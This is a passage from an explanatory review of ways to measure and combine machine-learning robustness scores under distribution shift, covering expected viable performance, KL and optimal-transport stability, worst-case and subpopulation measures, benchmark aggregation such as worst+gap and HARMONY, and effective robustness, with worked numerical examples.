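
### Expected viable performance

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, by McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, combines a threshold with an area. The score is the area under the performance curve up to the tolerated shift:

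$$\text{EVP}_\tau=\int_0^{D_\tau}P(s)\,ds$$

McCoppin and colleagues leave this area undivided, so a model scores higher both for performing better and for staying above the threshold at larger shifts. They object to plain areas because these include performance at perturbations so large that nobody would still use the classifier. For example, 0.500 of Model A's total area of 2.975 comes from the strip between levels 3 and 4, where its accuracy is 0.60 or less. Their example is a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten addresses. Above an error rate of 5%, its mistakes cost more than the labour it saves, so it doesn't matter whether the rate is 20% or 40%. They also criticize ROBY, a tool that divides the tolerated shift by the largest plausible perturbation, because this again requires choosing a range.

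In the running example, the score gives these results:

| Threshold | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.969 | 0 | 2.325 | C, A, B |
| 0.70 | 2.150 | 1.830 | 2.416 | C, A, B |
| 0.65 | 2.319 | 2.424 | 2.500 | C, B, A |
| 0.60 | 2.475 | 2.815 | 2.578 | B, C, A |

McCoppin and colleagues observed similar changes for four versions of one network on CIFAR-10. The version with standard training scored highest at accuracy thresholds above about 95%. The version trained on slightly perturbed images scored highest between 85% and 95%, and versions trained on larger perturbations did better at lower thresholds.

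The calculation also needs closely spaced levels. Their approximation sets performance below the threshold to zero before applying the trapezoidal rule. With only five levels and a threshold of 0.65, B scores 2.515 and C scores 2.375, which reverses their order in the table. They recommend small steps for this reason.

The objection to plain areas is right if someone will notice when performance becomes unacceptable and stop using the model. But if the photo app keeps sorting photos however blurred they are, the score omits mistakes beyond the threshold that still affect users. The threshold should therefore come from the application. For evaluators without a particular application, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default accuracy threshold based on a statistical effect size, which is 25% for ten classes. That is well above chance, but few people would keep using an app with such low accuracy.

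### The smallest harmful change of distribution

The amount of blur a model tolerates doesn't predict how well it will perform when users start photographing different things. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) consider all the ways existing cases could become more or less common, rather than fixing a kind of shift in advance. They look for the smallest change that raises the average loss to a stated limit. Loss measures how bad an answer is. For example, if a wrong category counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average loss is the error rate. The method needs no shifted test data, which is why Yu and colleagues list stability among the properties an evaluator can examine without OOD data.

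To measure the size of the change, Namkoong and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution Q and the original distribution P, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of each type of case and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are the same, and it grows when Q makes rare cases common. Stability at the limit y is the smallest divergence that does the damage:

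$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\big\{D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P): E_Q[R]\ge y\big\}$$

Here R is the loss and E_Q its average under Q. A larger value means a more stable model.

Suppose 90% of users' photographs show daylight scenes and 10% show night scenes. A model gets 5% of the daylight photographs and 45% of the night photographs wrong, so its average error is 9%. The developer's limit is 25%. If the share of night photographs rises to q, the error becomes 0.45q + 0.05(1 − q), which reaches 0.25 at q = 0.5. The stability is therefore

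$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}=0.511$$

Another model that gets 7% of the daylight photographs and 27% of the night photographs wrong has the same average error of 9%. But its error would reach the limit only if night photographs made up 90% of the total, and its stability is 1.758. An ordinary test that reported only the average error would not distinguish these models.

With many types of case, trying out every possible Q is impractical, but a classical result reduces the problem to a search for one number, λ:

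$$I_y(P)=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda y-\log E_P[e^{\lambda R}]\big\}$$

The worst distribution multiplies the share of each type of case by e^{λR} and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The evaluator raises λ until the average loss reaches the limit. For the first model above, this happens at λ = 5.49, where the ratio of daylight to night photographs has changed from 9:1 to 1:1.

In this calculation R is the expected error for a type of scene. If R were the right-or-wrong outcome for each photograph, the smallest harmful change would make all the wrongly sorted photographs more common. Stability would then depend only on the average error, and both models would score 0.110. The evaluator therefore has to decide which characteristics of the data may shift.

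Namkoong and colleagues made this decision in a test with health survey data from 2015. Three models predicted whether a person with a low income had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. The researchers allowed shifts in a few core variables, such as employment and health status, and trained an additional model to estimate the expected error for each combination of them. With a limit of about 44%, roughly three times the usual error, they obtained these results:

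| Model | Test error | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

LightGBM had the lowest error but also the lowest stability, and its performance fell substantially on data from later years while the other two models held up. It relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, whose distribution changed over time. LightGBM's decline supports the measure, but logistic regression and the random forest did about equally well in later years despite a large difference in stability. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for fine comparisons.

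High limits also make stability hard to estimate. The formula contains the average of e^{λR}, and λ rises with the limit, so a few very large losses come to dominate the average. Namkoong and colleagues analyse losses without an upper bound, such as the cost of waiting in a queue, whose probability of exceeding t falls roughly as e^{−σt}. With n observations, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks in proportion to

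$$n^{-\min\left(\frac{1}{2},\,\frac{\alpha}{\sigma y}\right)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where α is a number between 1/2 and 1 that describes the shape of the distribution. Up to a limit of y = 2α/σ the exponent is 1/2, as for an ordinary average, and four times as much data halves the error. At twice that limit the exponent is 1/4, and halving the error takes 16 times as much data. No cleverer estimator can avoid this cost. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but with a high limit their stability also depends on rare cases.

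### Corrupted data and changed populations

The KL divergence is infinite if Q contains any case that has probability zero under P. Stability in this form can therefore cover a rise in the share of night photographs, but not the arrival of blur in a dataset that has none. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, remove this restriction by using optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the cost of turning one into the other. Every example starts with its original input x̂ and a weight of 1. Changing the input to x and the weight to w costs

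$$\theta_1\,w\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\theta_2\,\phi(w),\qquad \phi(w)=w\log w-w+1$$

The term with θ₁ penalizes corrupting data, and the term with θ₂ penalizes making some examples more common than others. Labels stay fixed, and the weights must average 1. Stability is the smallest average penalty for a shift that raises the weighted loss to the limit.

If θ₁ is infinite, no input can change, and the measure reduces to the version based on KL divergence. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change, so the data can only be corrupted. The smallest shift that raises a classifier's error from 10% to 30% then moves the 20% of examples nearest to its decision boundary across it. When both constants are finite, they determine how much corrupting the data counts relative to changing the population, and the evaluator has to choose them.

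The best model can depend on this rate. Blanchet and colleagues trained small neural networks in three ways to predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. Adversarial training produced the most stable network when corruption counted little towards the size of the shift, whereas a method that emphasises high-loss examples did so when reweighting counted little. Both methods produced much more stable networks than ordinary training. The same pattern appeared in data on health insurance and on deaths from COVID-19.

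### The worst loss within a given shift

Instead of fixing a loss and looking for the smallest shift that causes it, an evaluator can fix the amount of shift and look for the greatest loss within it:

$$W(\rho)=\sup_Q\big\{E_Q[R]: D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\big\}$$

Plotting W against ρ gives a worst-case curve. For the first model in the day-and-night example, the curve rises from an error of 9% at a divergence of 0 to 17% at 0.154 and 25% at 0.511. The worst error and the stability are inverse readings of this curve, the first starting from the horizontal axis and the second from the vertical. The worst error within a divergence of 0.511 is 25%, so the stability at a limit of 25% is 0.511.

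Namkoong and colleagues prefer to fix the loss because people can usually say what loss they would accept, but not what KL divergence is plausible. That is a good reason to fix the loss, but the resulting stability score is a KL divergence, so it is just as hard to interpret. Readers can use a stability of 0.511 to rank a model, but to judge whether the model is safe, they need to compare that score with the divergences between real datasets.

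*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses the whole curve to train models. It sets an acceptable loss τ and allows extra loss in proportion to the shift, so that W(ρ) ≤ τ + kρ for every ρ. Training minimizes k, the slope of the lowest straight line from τ that never falls below the curve.

The size of a subpopulation is easier to understand than a divergence. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) measures the highest expected loss in any subsample that makes up a given share of the data. In the day-and-night example, the worst 20% consists of all the night photographs and an equal number of daylight ones, with an error of 25%. A subsample with share α can make any type of case at most 1/α times as common as before, here five times, so the share also limits the size of the shift. *Evaluating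 Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) reports either the worst loss for a chosen share or the smallest share for which the worst loss is still acceptable. For data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it suggests a share of 5%, because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over is about that size.

The choice between KL divergence and subpopulation size can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier mix of users' photographs, with 70% at blur level 0 and only 1% at level 4, and suppose that this mix can change while accuracy at each level stays the same. The table shows how large a change it takes to lower average accuracy to 0.70:

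| Model | Accuracy with the original mix | KL divergence (higher is better) | Share of photographs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.908 | 1.001 | 12.0% |
| B | 0.741 | 0.685 | 14.0% |
| C | 0.926 | 0.632 | 9.8% |

C is the least robust model by KL divergence and the most robust by subpopulation size. It is wrong on 90% of photographs at blur level 4. The smallest harmful shift, as measured by KL divergence, raises the share of these photographs from 1% to 23%. A subsample of 9.8% of the data can raise it to only about 10%, so C's errors on them do less damage. Whether C is a safe choice depends on how much more common heavy blur could become.

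### Worst-case curves and measured curves

A worst-case curve can't improve as the allowed shift grows, because a larger allowance includes all the smaller changes, but a curve measured on chosen test sets can, because each point comes from one particular change, which may be harmless or even helpful. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes the worst-case loss as a conservative upper bound on the loss under an unknown shift. It isn't a forecast, because the actual shift may be less harmful than the worst one allowed.

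Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how close this bound can come to a real result, using a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and data from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital. Doctors there ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The researchers held the distribution of demographics and disease fixed and varied only test ordering. The worst 39% of patients had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single hospital in the same network, and a hospital that ordered more tests for other patients could have had a better result.

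Such estimates can also be biased, because the expected loss for each type of patient isn't directly observable. Another model has to predict it, and its errors can carry over into the estimated worst case. Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a correction for this bias. Li and colleagues dispute that it works, point to errors in its proof and offer a different estimator.

In other tests, large shifts have done far less harm than the worst case. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested two forecasting models, without retraining them, in nine combinations of dataset and shift. In seven of the nine, the models did as well as before or better. The largest shifts by statistical distance were to off-peak periods, where both models improved. Across all 18 results, the correlation between the size of a shift and the loss of performance was −0.51, so larger shifts tended to do less harm. An evaluator who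 ordered these test sets by distance and looked for the point where performance becomes unacceptable would learn little about shifts of the same size in other directions.

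## Combining different kinds of shift

Blur is only one of the things that can go wrong with a photograph. Users of the photo app also take noisy pictures in the dark, photograph scenes in fog and upload heavily compressed files. These shifts have no common axis, because no width of blur filter corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres. The developer therefore has to compute a score for each kind of shift and then combine the scores. Suppose models A, B and C get the following area scores, with the scores for blur carried over from the equally spaced levels:

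| Model | Blur | Noise | Fog | Compression | Average | Average rank | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.744 | 0.620 | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.711 | 1.625 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.701 | 2.500 | 0.690 |
| C | 0.744 | 0.560 | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 1.875 | 0.560 |

C has the highest average accuracy, A has the best average rank, and B has the highest accuracy on its worst kind of shift. Average accuracy is the expected accuracy if all four kinds of shift are equally common. Accuracy on the worst kind matters to someone who may face only that kind, such as a user who always takes photos in the dark.

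Ranking does not require scores to share a unit, so an evaluator can combine accuracies with forecast errors in metres. But ranks do not reflect the size of a difference. C's lead of 0.18 over A in fog counts no more than A's lead of 0.02 over C under compression. Ranks also depend on which other models are included. If two new models scored between A and C in fog and below both on everything else, C would overtake A on average rank, even though the results of A and C had not changed.

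### Averages of ratios

Many benchmarks divide each error by a reference model's error before averaging, as the mCE does. The ranking can then depend on the reference. Suppose model X has error rates of 0.10 under blur and 0.40 in fog, and model Y has 0.20 under both:

| Reference | X's ratios | X's average | Y's ratios | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 |
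| Y | 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 |

Lower values are better, so each model ranks first when it is the reference. The reference's errors determine the weights, as AlexNet's do in the mCE. With X as the reference, a percentage point of error under blur counts four times as much as one under fog, whereas the two count equally with Y as the reference.

Fleming and Wallace pointed out this problem in 1986 in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, an article about comparing the speed of computers, and recommended the geometric mean for such ratios. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For errors e₁ to eₙ and reference errors r₁ to rₙ it is

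$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i}{r_i}\right)^{1/n}=\frac{\left(\prod_i e_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i r_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator is the same for every model, so the choice of reference can't affect the ranking. X and Y tie whichever reference is used, since both have a geometric mean error of 0.20.

The geometric mean gives errors near zero too much influence because it treats equal percentage changes as equally important. Reducing a model's error under blur from 0.002 to 0.001 removes one mistake per thousand photographs, but it improves the score as much as reducing its error in fog from 0.40 to 0.20, which removes 200. A model with no errors under blur gets a perfect score of zero even if it is always wrong in fog. An evaluator can prevent this by adding a small constant to every error, but the size of the constant may then affect the ranking. She can also use accuracies instead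 of errors. The geometric mean accuracy is 0.735 for X and 0.800 for Y, so the two no longer tie, but accuracies near zero now have too much influence.

### Quality and stability in ControlledShifts

The trajectory benchmark *ControlledShifts*, whose score combines geometric and arithmetic means, takes about 45,000 traffic scenes from one dataset and splits them in three ways. Each split holds out about 15% of the scenes for testing:

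- BackgroundAgents holds out the scenes with the most road users that are irrelevant to the car's behaviour, and removes these road users from them. A good model's predictions should not change.
- EgoSafeShift holds out the scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance to the car.
- Environments holds out distinctive road layouts, mainly long, straight roads with few crossings.

Every model trains afresh on each split. The evaluation then measures five types of error on familiar ("seen") and held-out ("unseen") scenes, including the distance between the predicted and the true final position and the rate of predicted collisions. For each type of error m, the ratio ρ is the reference's error divided by the model's error, so higher values are better. The score on one benchmark is

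$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\rho_{m,\text{seen}}\;\rho_{m,\text{unseen}}}$$

and the final score is the average of r over the three benchmarks.

This formula produces two scores that differ only in the reference. For "quality", the reference is a small naive model that sees neither the map nor other road users. For "stability", it is the tested model's own result after training on a random split, where the test scenes resemble the training scenes. Averaging the published results over the three benchmarks gives:

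| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite. *ControlledShifts* interprets this as a sign that the two references capture complementary aspects of robustness. But the naive model ranks first in stability only because of Environments, where it scores 1.19. It scores 0.95 on each of the other two benchmarks, and its average over those two would put it fourth. Even on familiar scenes in Environments, its final-position error is 8.0 metres, compared with 10.6 in the random split. A stability above 1 can therefore mean that the scenes were easier.

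The choice of reference still affects the ranking because the geometric mean combines only the seen and unseen results. When quality is recalculated from the published errors, MTR scores 1.10 and AutoBot 1.00 with AutoBot as the reference, but AutoBot scores 1.21 and MTR 1.00 with MTR as the reference. AutoBot has a much lower collision rate, while MTR's average position error is less than half of AutoBot's, and the reference determines which difference counts for more. A geometric mean over all the ratios would put AutoBot about 5% ahead with either reference.

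The arithmetic mean also lets large ratios offset a poor safety result. Wayformer has the highest quality, but its collision rate is worse than the naive model's on all three benchmarks. On BackgroundAgents its collision ratio is 0.66, which has little effect next to ratios of 4 to 5 for the three position errors. *ControlledShifts* calls the choice of reference an open problem. A model that assumes constant speed would be easier to interpret, but it predicts so badly that comparisons with it would be less informative.

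### Correlated kinds of shift

The held-out sets of any two of these benchmarks share at most 9% of their scenes, but different test data can still expose the same weakness. Suppose the developer of the photo app replaces her one noise test with three, for different sorts of noise, and each model scores the same on all three. Noise tests now make up half of the six tests. The averages become 0.681 for A, 0.697 for B and 0.677 for C, which reverses the order from C, A, B to B, A, C. She has learned nothing new about the models, but their results under noise now count three times instead of once. Each model's worst result stays the same, which is an advantage of scoring by the worst result.

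Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a way to detect such double counting. They train three copies of the same network. The standard copy (0) sees only clean images, copy 1 sees corruption 1 on half of its training images, and copy 2 sees corruption 2 on half of its own. If training on either corruption also helps with the other, the two overlap. Let R be the accuracy under a corruption divided by clean accuracy, with the corruption as the subscript and the copy as the superscript. The overlapping score is

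$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{0}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{0}}+\frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{0}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}$$

For example, suppose the standard copy keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under both blur and noise. The copy trained on blur keeps 80% under blur and 60% under noise, and the copy trained on noise keeps 90% under noise and 70% under blur. Under noise, training on blur gains 10 points and training on noise gains 40, a ratio of 0.25. Under blur, training on noise gains 20 points and training on blur gains 30, a ratio of 0.67. The overlap between blur and noise is the mean of the two ratios, 0.46, compared with 1 for a corruption's overlap with itself.

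Laugros and colleagues applied this to all pairs of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, with two network designs that gave very similar results. The corruptions that damage texture, namely noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, overlapped considerably. The researchers then compared a standard network with four networks whose training had made them more robust on ImageNet-C. The table shows corruption errors relative to AlexNet, where lower is better. "Border" masks the edge of the image and "obstruction" covers a square inside it. Neither belongs to ImageNet-C or overlaps with any corruption in it:

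| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods help more with the eight overlapping corruptions (three types of noise, four types of blur, and pixelation) than with the other seven. ANT beats AugMix on the average of all 15 (about 64 compared with 66) because the overlapping group has 53% of the weight. If that group had less than a third of the weight, AugMix would have the better average. The last two columns give a stronger reason to be cautious about the average, because DeepAugment is the best of the five networks on ImageNet-C but the worst on both new corruptions.

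Laugros and colleagues attribute the larger gains directly to the benchmark's imbalance, since researchers had used ImageNet-C to judge their methods, but the table doesn't prove this. Errors on the overlapping corruptions were higher to begin with, which left more room for improvement, and noise and blur may be easier to train for.

Whether overlap is a fault depends on what the average is for. If the weights represent how often each kind of shift occurs in use, and all three types of noise are common, noise should count three times even if the types overlap completely. But if the tests are a sample meant to represent many untested corruptions, a weakness shouldn't count more because several tests happen to expose it. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. An evaluator can also keep all the tests and average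 within each overlapping group first, which would restore the original ranking of A, B and C.

### Average, worst case and worst+gap

An average may also fail to predict how a model will do under a kind of shift that nobody tested. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, set out to estimate a model's largest error over all the environments it could encounter, where an environment is a set of conditions such as a hospital or a style of image. Evaluators usually have data from only a few environments. They train on all but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for each environment and average the errors. Hwang and colleagues instead propose the score

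$$\text{worst+gap}=e_{\max}+\frac{e_{\max}-e_{\min}}{N-2}$$

where N is the number of environments and the two e's are the largest and smallest errors. The worst environment tested is probably not the worst possible, so the score adds a margin that grows with the spread of the results and shrinks as N increases.

Two theorems support the score, each based on a different assumption. One assumes that the errors in different environments are independent draws from a uniform distribution between a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ², the largest possible error is then

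$$b=\frac{N+1}{N}\,e_{\max}+O\!\left(\frac{b-a}{N\delta}\right)$$

The spread b − a appears only in the remainder, whose size the theorem doesn't specify exactly, and the factor (N + 1)/N is the same for every model. By itself, this result supports ranking by the worst error more than adding the gap. A short calculation gives better support for adding the gap. For uniform errors, the observed maximum falls short of b by (b − a)/(N + 1) on average, which is also the average of the observed gap divided by N − 1. Adding the gap divided by N − 1 to the worst error would therefore give b on average.

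The other theorem assumes that the observed maximum lies within (b − a)/N of b, and the observed minimum within (b − a)/N of a. The observed gap is then at least (N − 2)/N of the full range, so dividing it by N − 2 gives at least (b − a)/N. The observed maximum is at most that far below b, so the worst+gap score can't be lower than b. The proof is correct, but the assumption is strong. If errors are uniform, as in the previous theorem, both conditions hold only 42% of the time with five environments.

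The theorems also don't cover environments that differ systematically from those tested. The standard illustration is ColoredMNIST, in which a model sorts coloured handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape has an error of 0.25. The colour also predicts the label, but its accuracy varies between environments. Hwang and colleagues consider three environments, in which the colour is right 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. A model that uses only colour has a worst error of 0.20 across these three, so it beats the shape model, although it would fail completely in an environment where the colours are reversed.

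Adding the gap gives the colour model 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the shape model now wins with 0.25. But this result depends on using only three environments. With five spread over the same range, the colour model scores 0.20 + 0.10/3 = 0.233 and wins again. The added term shrinks with more environments, on the assumption that they are evidence that the tests have covered the possible range, but here all the environments share the same bias.

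To compare the measures, Hwang and colleagues built datasets for which they could compute the largest error directly. Their version of ColoredMNIST has 101 environments, in which the strength of the link between colour and label ranges from 0 to 1. Most of the training environments came from 0.8 to 0.9 and a few from 0.1 to 0.2. In 12 such configurations, the researchers trained 14 algorithms three times each. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure's ranking and the ranking by true largest error, where 1 means full agreement and −1 means the opposite order.

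The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.91 for worst+gap and from −0.46 to 0.72 for the average. Worst+gap did better in all 12 configurations. It picked the truly best algorithm in 25 of 36 cases, compared with 9 for the average. Choosing by the average could raise the worst error by about 70 percentage points. On a similar dataset of coloured cats and dogs, the penalty was 10.1 points when choosing by worst+gap and 39.3 when choosing by the average.

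These datasets contain a misleading cue that works in most of the training environments, which is the hardest case for an average. Hwang and colleagues also applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to two ordinary image collections, giving each 64 environments. The advantage of worst+gap was much smaller there, with a mean correlation over 12 runs of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the average. The experiments all measured success by a worst error, so they can't show that worst+gap is better for someone who cares about the average error in use.

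They also tested whether the gap is necessary:

| Rank correlation with the true worst error | Worst only | Gap only | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.749 | 0.694 | 0.720 |
| Coloured cats and dogs | 0.556 | 0.662 | 0.641 |
| CIFAR-10 with coloured lines | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.632 |

Worst+gap is best on only one of the three datasets but never does badly. However, improving a result can worsen the score. In the running example, with error defined as 1 minus the area score, A scores 0.450, B 0.320 and C 0.610. If C's area score in fog rises from 0.900 to 0.950 and nothing else changes, its worst+gap score worsens to 0.635. Ranking by the worst result alone doesn't have this problem.

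### A better average from one domain

ColoredMNIST also provides a real example of how an average can improve without any progress on the hardest shift. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, tested several training methods on three domains in which the colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images. They trained on two domains and tested on the third. ARM is an older method that adapts a model to the data it meets, and TCRI is their own, which tries to separate stable features from those that vary between domains. The figures are accuracies in percent:

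| Method | 90% agreement | 80% agreement | 10% agreement | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.8 | 72.8 | 10.0 | 51.5 | 10.0 |
| ARM | 81.9 | 74.5 | 10.2 | 55.6 | 10.2 |
| TCRI | 54.7 | 60.1 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.0 |

ARM improves the average by about 4 points, and 84% of that gain comes from the domain with 90% agreement. Its accuracy there is above 75%, the most that shape alone allows, so it must be using colour, which makes it fail in the third domain. ARM and TCRI have almost the same average, but their worst results differ by 43 points.

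TCRI's higher worst result isn't clearly a success either, because it is little better than the roughly 50% expected by chance with two classes. The comparison also depends on how Salaudeen and Koyejo chose among trained versions of each model. They chose TCRI's version by a measure of how well it had separated the features, and the other methods' versions by accuracy on familiar domains. When they chose using held-out data from the test domain instead, an older method called IRM reached 73.0%, 72.2% and 51.0%, whereas its worst result had been 10.0%.

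Improving the worst result can also make other results worse. In another of their tests, on pictures from different art styles, a version of TCRI raised the worst accuracy from 31.2% to 62.3% but scored only 65.0% on photographs, where ordinary training reached 97.6%. A user who has only photographs would do better with ordinary training, but couldn't tell this from either the average or the worst result.

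### Separate results or a single score

Per-shift reporting, which gives the result for each kind and level of shift separately, is most useful to someone who wants to repair a model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, tested robot control models on tasks such as grasping a particular part of an object. They changed the lighting and the camera's viewpoint at three levels of severity. The best model at grasping under normal conditions succeeded in 80% of trials, but this fell to 55% under the largest change of viewpoint and 15% under the largest change of lighting. Two models had similar success on a toggling task, 85% and 79%, but under severe lighting changes one kept 83% and the other only 11%.

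Xu and colleagues summarise each kind of change by the area under the success curve, but they don't combine the kinds. The π₀ family of models was the most robust to changes in viewpoint, while the DP3 model was the most robust to changes in lighting, so they argue that a single figure for perceptual robustness would obscure which part of the visual system needs work. They could not have worked out where to make their own repair from an average over viewpoint and lighting. Adjusting only the output of one model's visual component gave an area of 71.0% under changes in viewpoint, compared with 69.3% for adjusting the much larger network behind it.

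*ControlledShifts* also shows the value of separate results. Compared with familiar scenes, the average collision rate fell by 22% on BackgroundAgents and rose by 26% on EgoSafeShift. The rate may have fallen on BackgroundAgents because background road users had been removed from the held-out scenes, leaving less to collide with. A combined score would offset this apparent improvement against the real danger on EgoSafeShift.

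A reader could also keep the single score and ask how well it represents its parts. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes a measure called HARMONY for this purpose. It sorts a benchmark's questions into k groups on which a language model gives similar predictions. Such groups need not match the labels in the data, since even one hospital's tissue slides can contain hidden groups that recur elsewhere, as Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022), in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*, observe. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is Pᵢ, HARMONY is

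$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i\propto w_i\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{P_i-\mu}{b}\Big)^2\right)$$

where μ is the overall accuracy, the pᵢ add up to 1, and b determines how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy moves away from μ. HARMONY is 1 if all groups are equally large and the model does equally well on each. It falls if one group dominates the benchmark or if few groups are close to the average.

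The researchers computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, then removed similar questions to make the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a high-HARMONY benchmark of yes-or-no questions, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Part of this difference may come from the design, because they removed up to half of the questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY and as little as 5% from those with high HARMONY. They did, however, examine how sensitive the results were to this rate. They separately followed two OLMo models through training. After an initial dip, HARMONY rose steadily while accuracy changed only slightly, so performance was becoming more even in a way that average accuracy did not show.

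HARMONY's b depends on the typical spread of the model's own results, so deviations from the average count less for a model that varies more. HARMONY therefore doesn't measure how far the parts are from the average. In the running example, with the four kinds of shift as equally large groups, it is 0.99 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.52 for A. C scores higher than A, although C's results range from 0.560 to 0.900 and A's only from 0.620 to 0.760. Hand's comparison with rulers whose units depend on the person applies here too. *The Flaw of Averages* presents HARMONY as a supplement to separate results, because it can't identify the weak group. The paper also argues that a full list of results isn't enough, because a list doesn't show compactly whether the average is representative.

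Separate results are also noisier, because each uses only part of the data. If each kind of shift has its own 1,000 photographs, averaging over 15 kinds reduces the standard error of an accuracy near 0.70 from 0.014 to 0.004. Reusing the same photographs reduces this benefit, because an unusually difficult set lowers all 15 results together. The worst result is especially prone to noise. If a model's true accuracy is 0.70 under all 15 kinds, the lowest of its measured results will be about 0.675 on average, and it will fall further as the evaluator adds more kinds.

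Random error gives developers more favorable results to quote selectively. If two models are equally good under all 15 kinds of shift, and a developer tests each kind for a difference at the usual 5% significance level, she has a 54% chance of finding at least one by luck, assuming independent tests. Even when the results are accurate, developers can make conflicting claims. In the running example, A's developer can truthfully advertise first place under compression, B's under noise and C's in fog.

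A table also leaves the weighting to each reader. This helps a hospital that knows which scanners it uses, but a reader without that knowledge will probably average the columns by eye or remember the most striking one. Publishing a score with stated weights at least lets other people criticize the weights. The evaluator can also report how far the weights would have to change to affect the decision. In the running example, if the other three kinds of shift share the remaining weight equally, C has the highest average when noise has less than about 41% of the weight, and B does above that. The developer therefore only needs to know whether noisy photographs are likely to exceed that share.

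## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Whatever the weights, a high area score can have two causes. The model may resist the shift, or it may be a better classifier on almost any data. Someone choosing a photo app may not care which, but a researcher testing a robustness intervention does. Retention doesn't reliably separate the two, so evaluators also compare a model with a trend fitted to many other models.

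### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call the OOD accuracy beyond such a trend effective robustness. To calculate it, the evaluator measures the accuracy of baseline models, which have no special protection against shift, on an ID and an OOD test set, and fits a line through the resulting pairs of accuracies. The line predicts a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its actual OOD accuracy minus this prediction.

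A straight line through raw accuracies can't hold over the whole range, because accuracy stops at 1. The evaluator therefore fits the line on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches the differences near 0 and 1. The step from 0.98 to 0.99, which halves the errors, is more than 17 times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.51. With slope w and intercept b, effective robustness is

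$$\text{ER}=P_{\text{OOD}}-\text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(P_{\text{ID}})+b\big)$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit and turns the result back into an accuracy.

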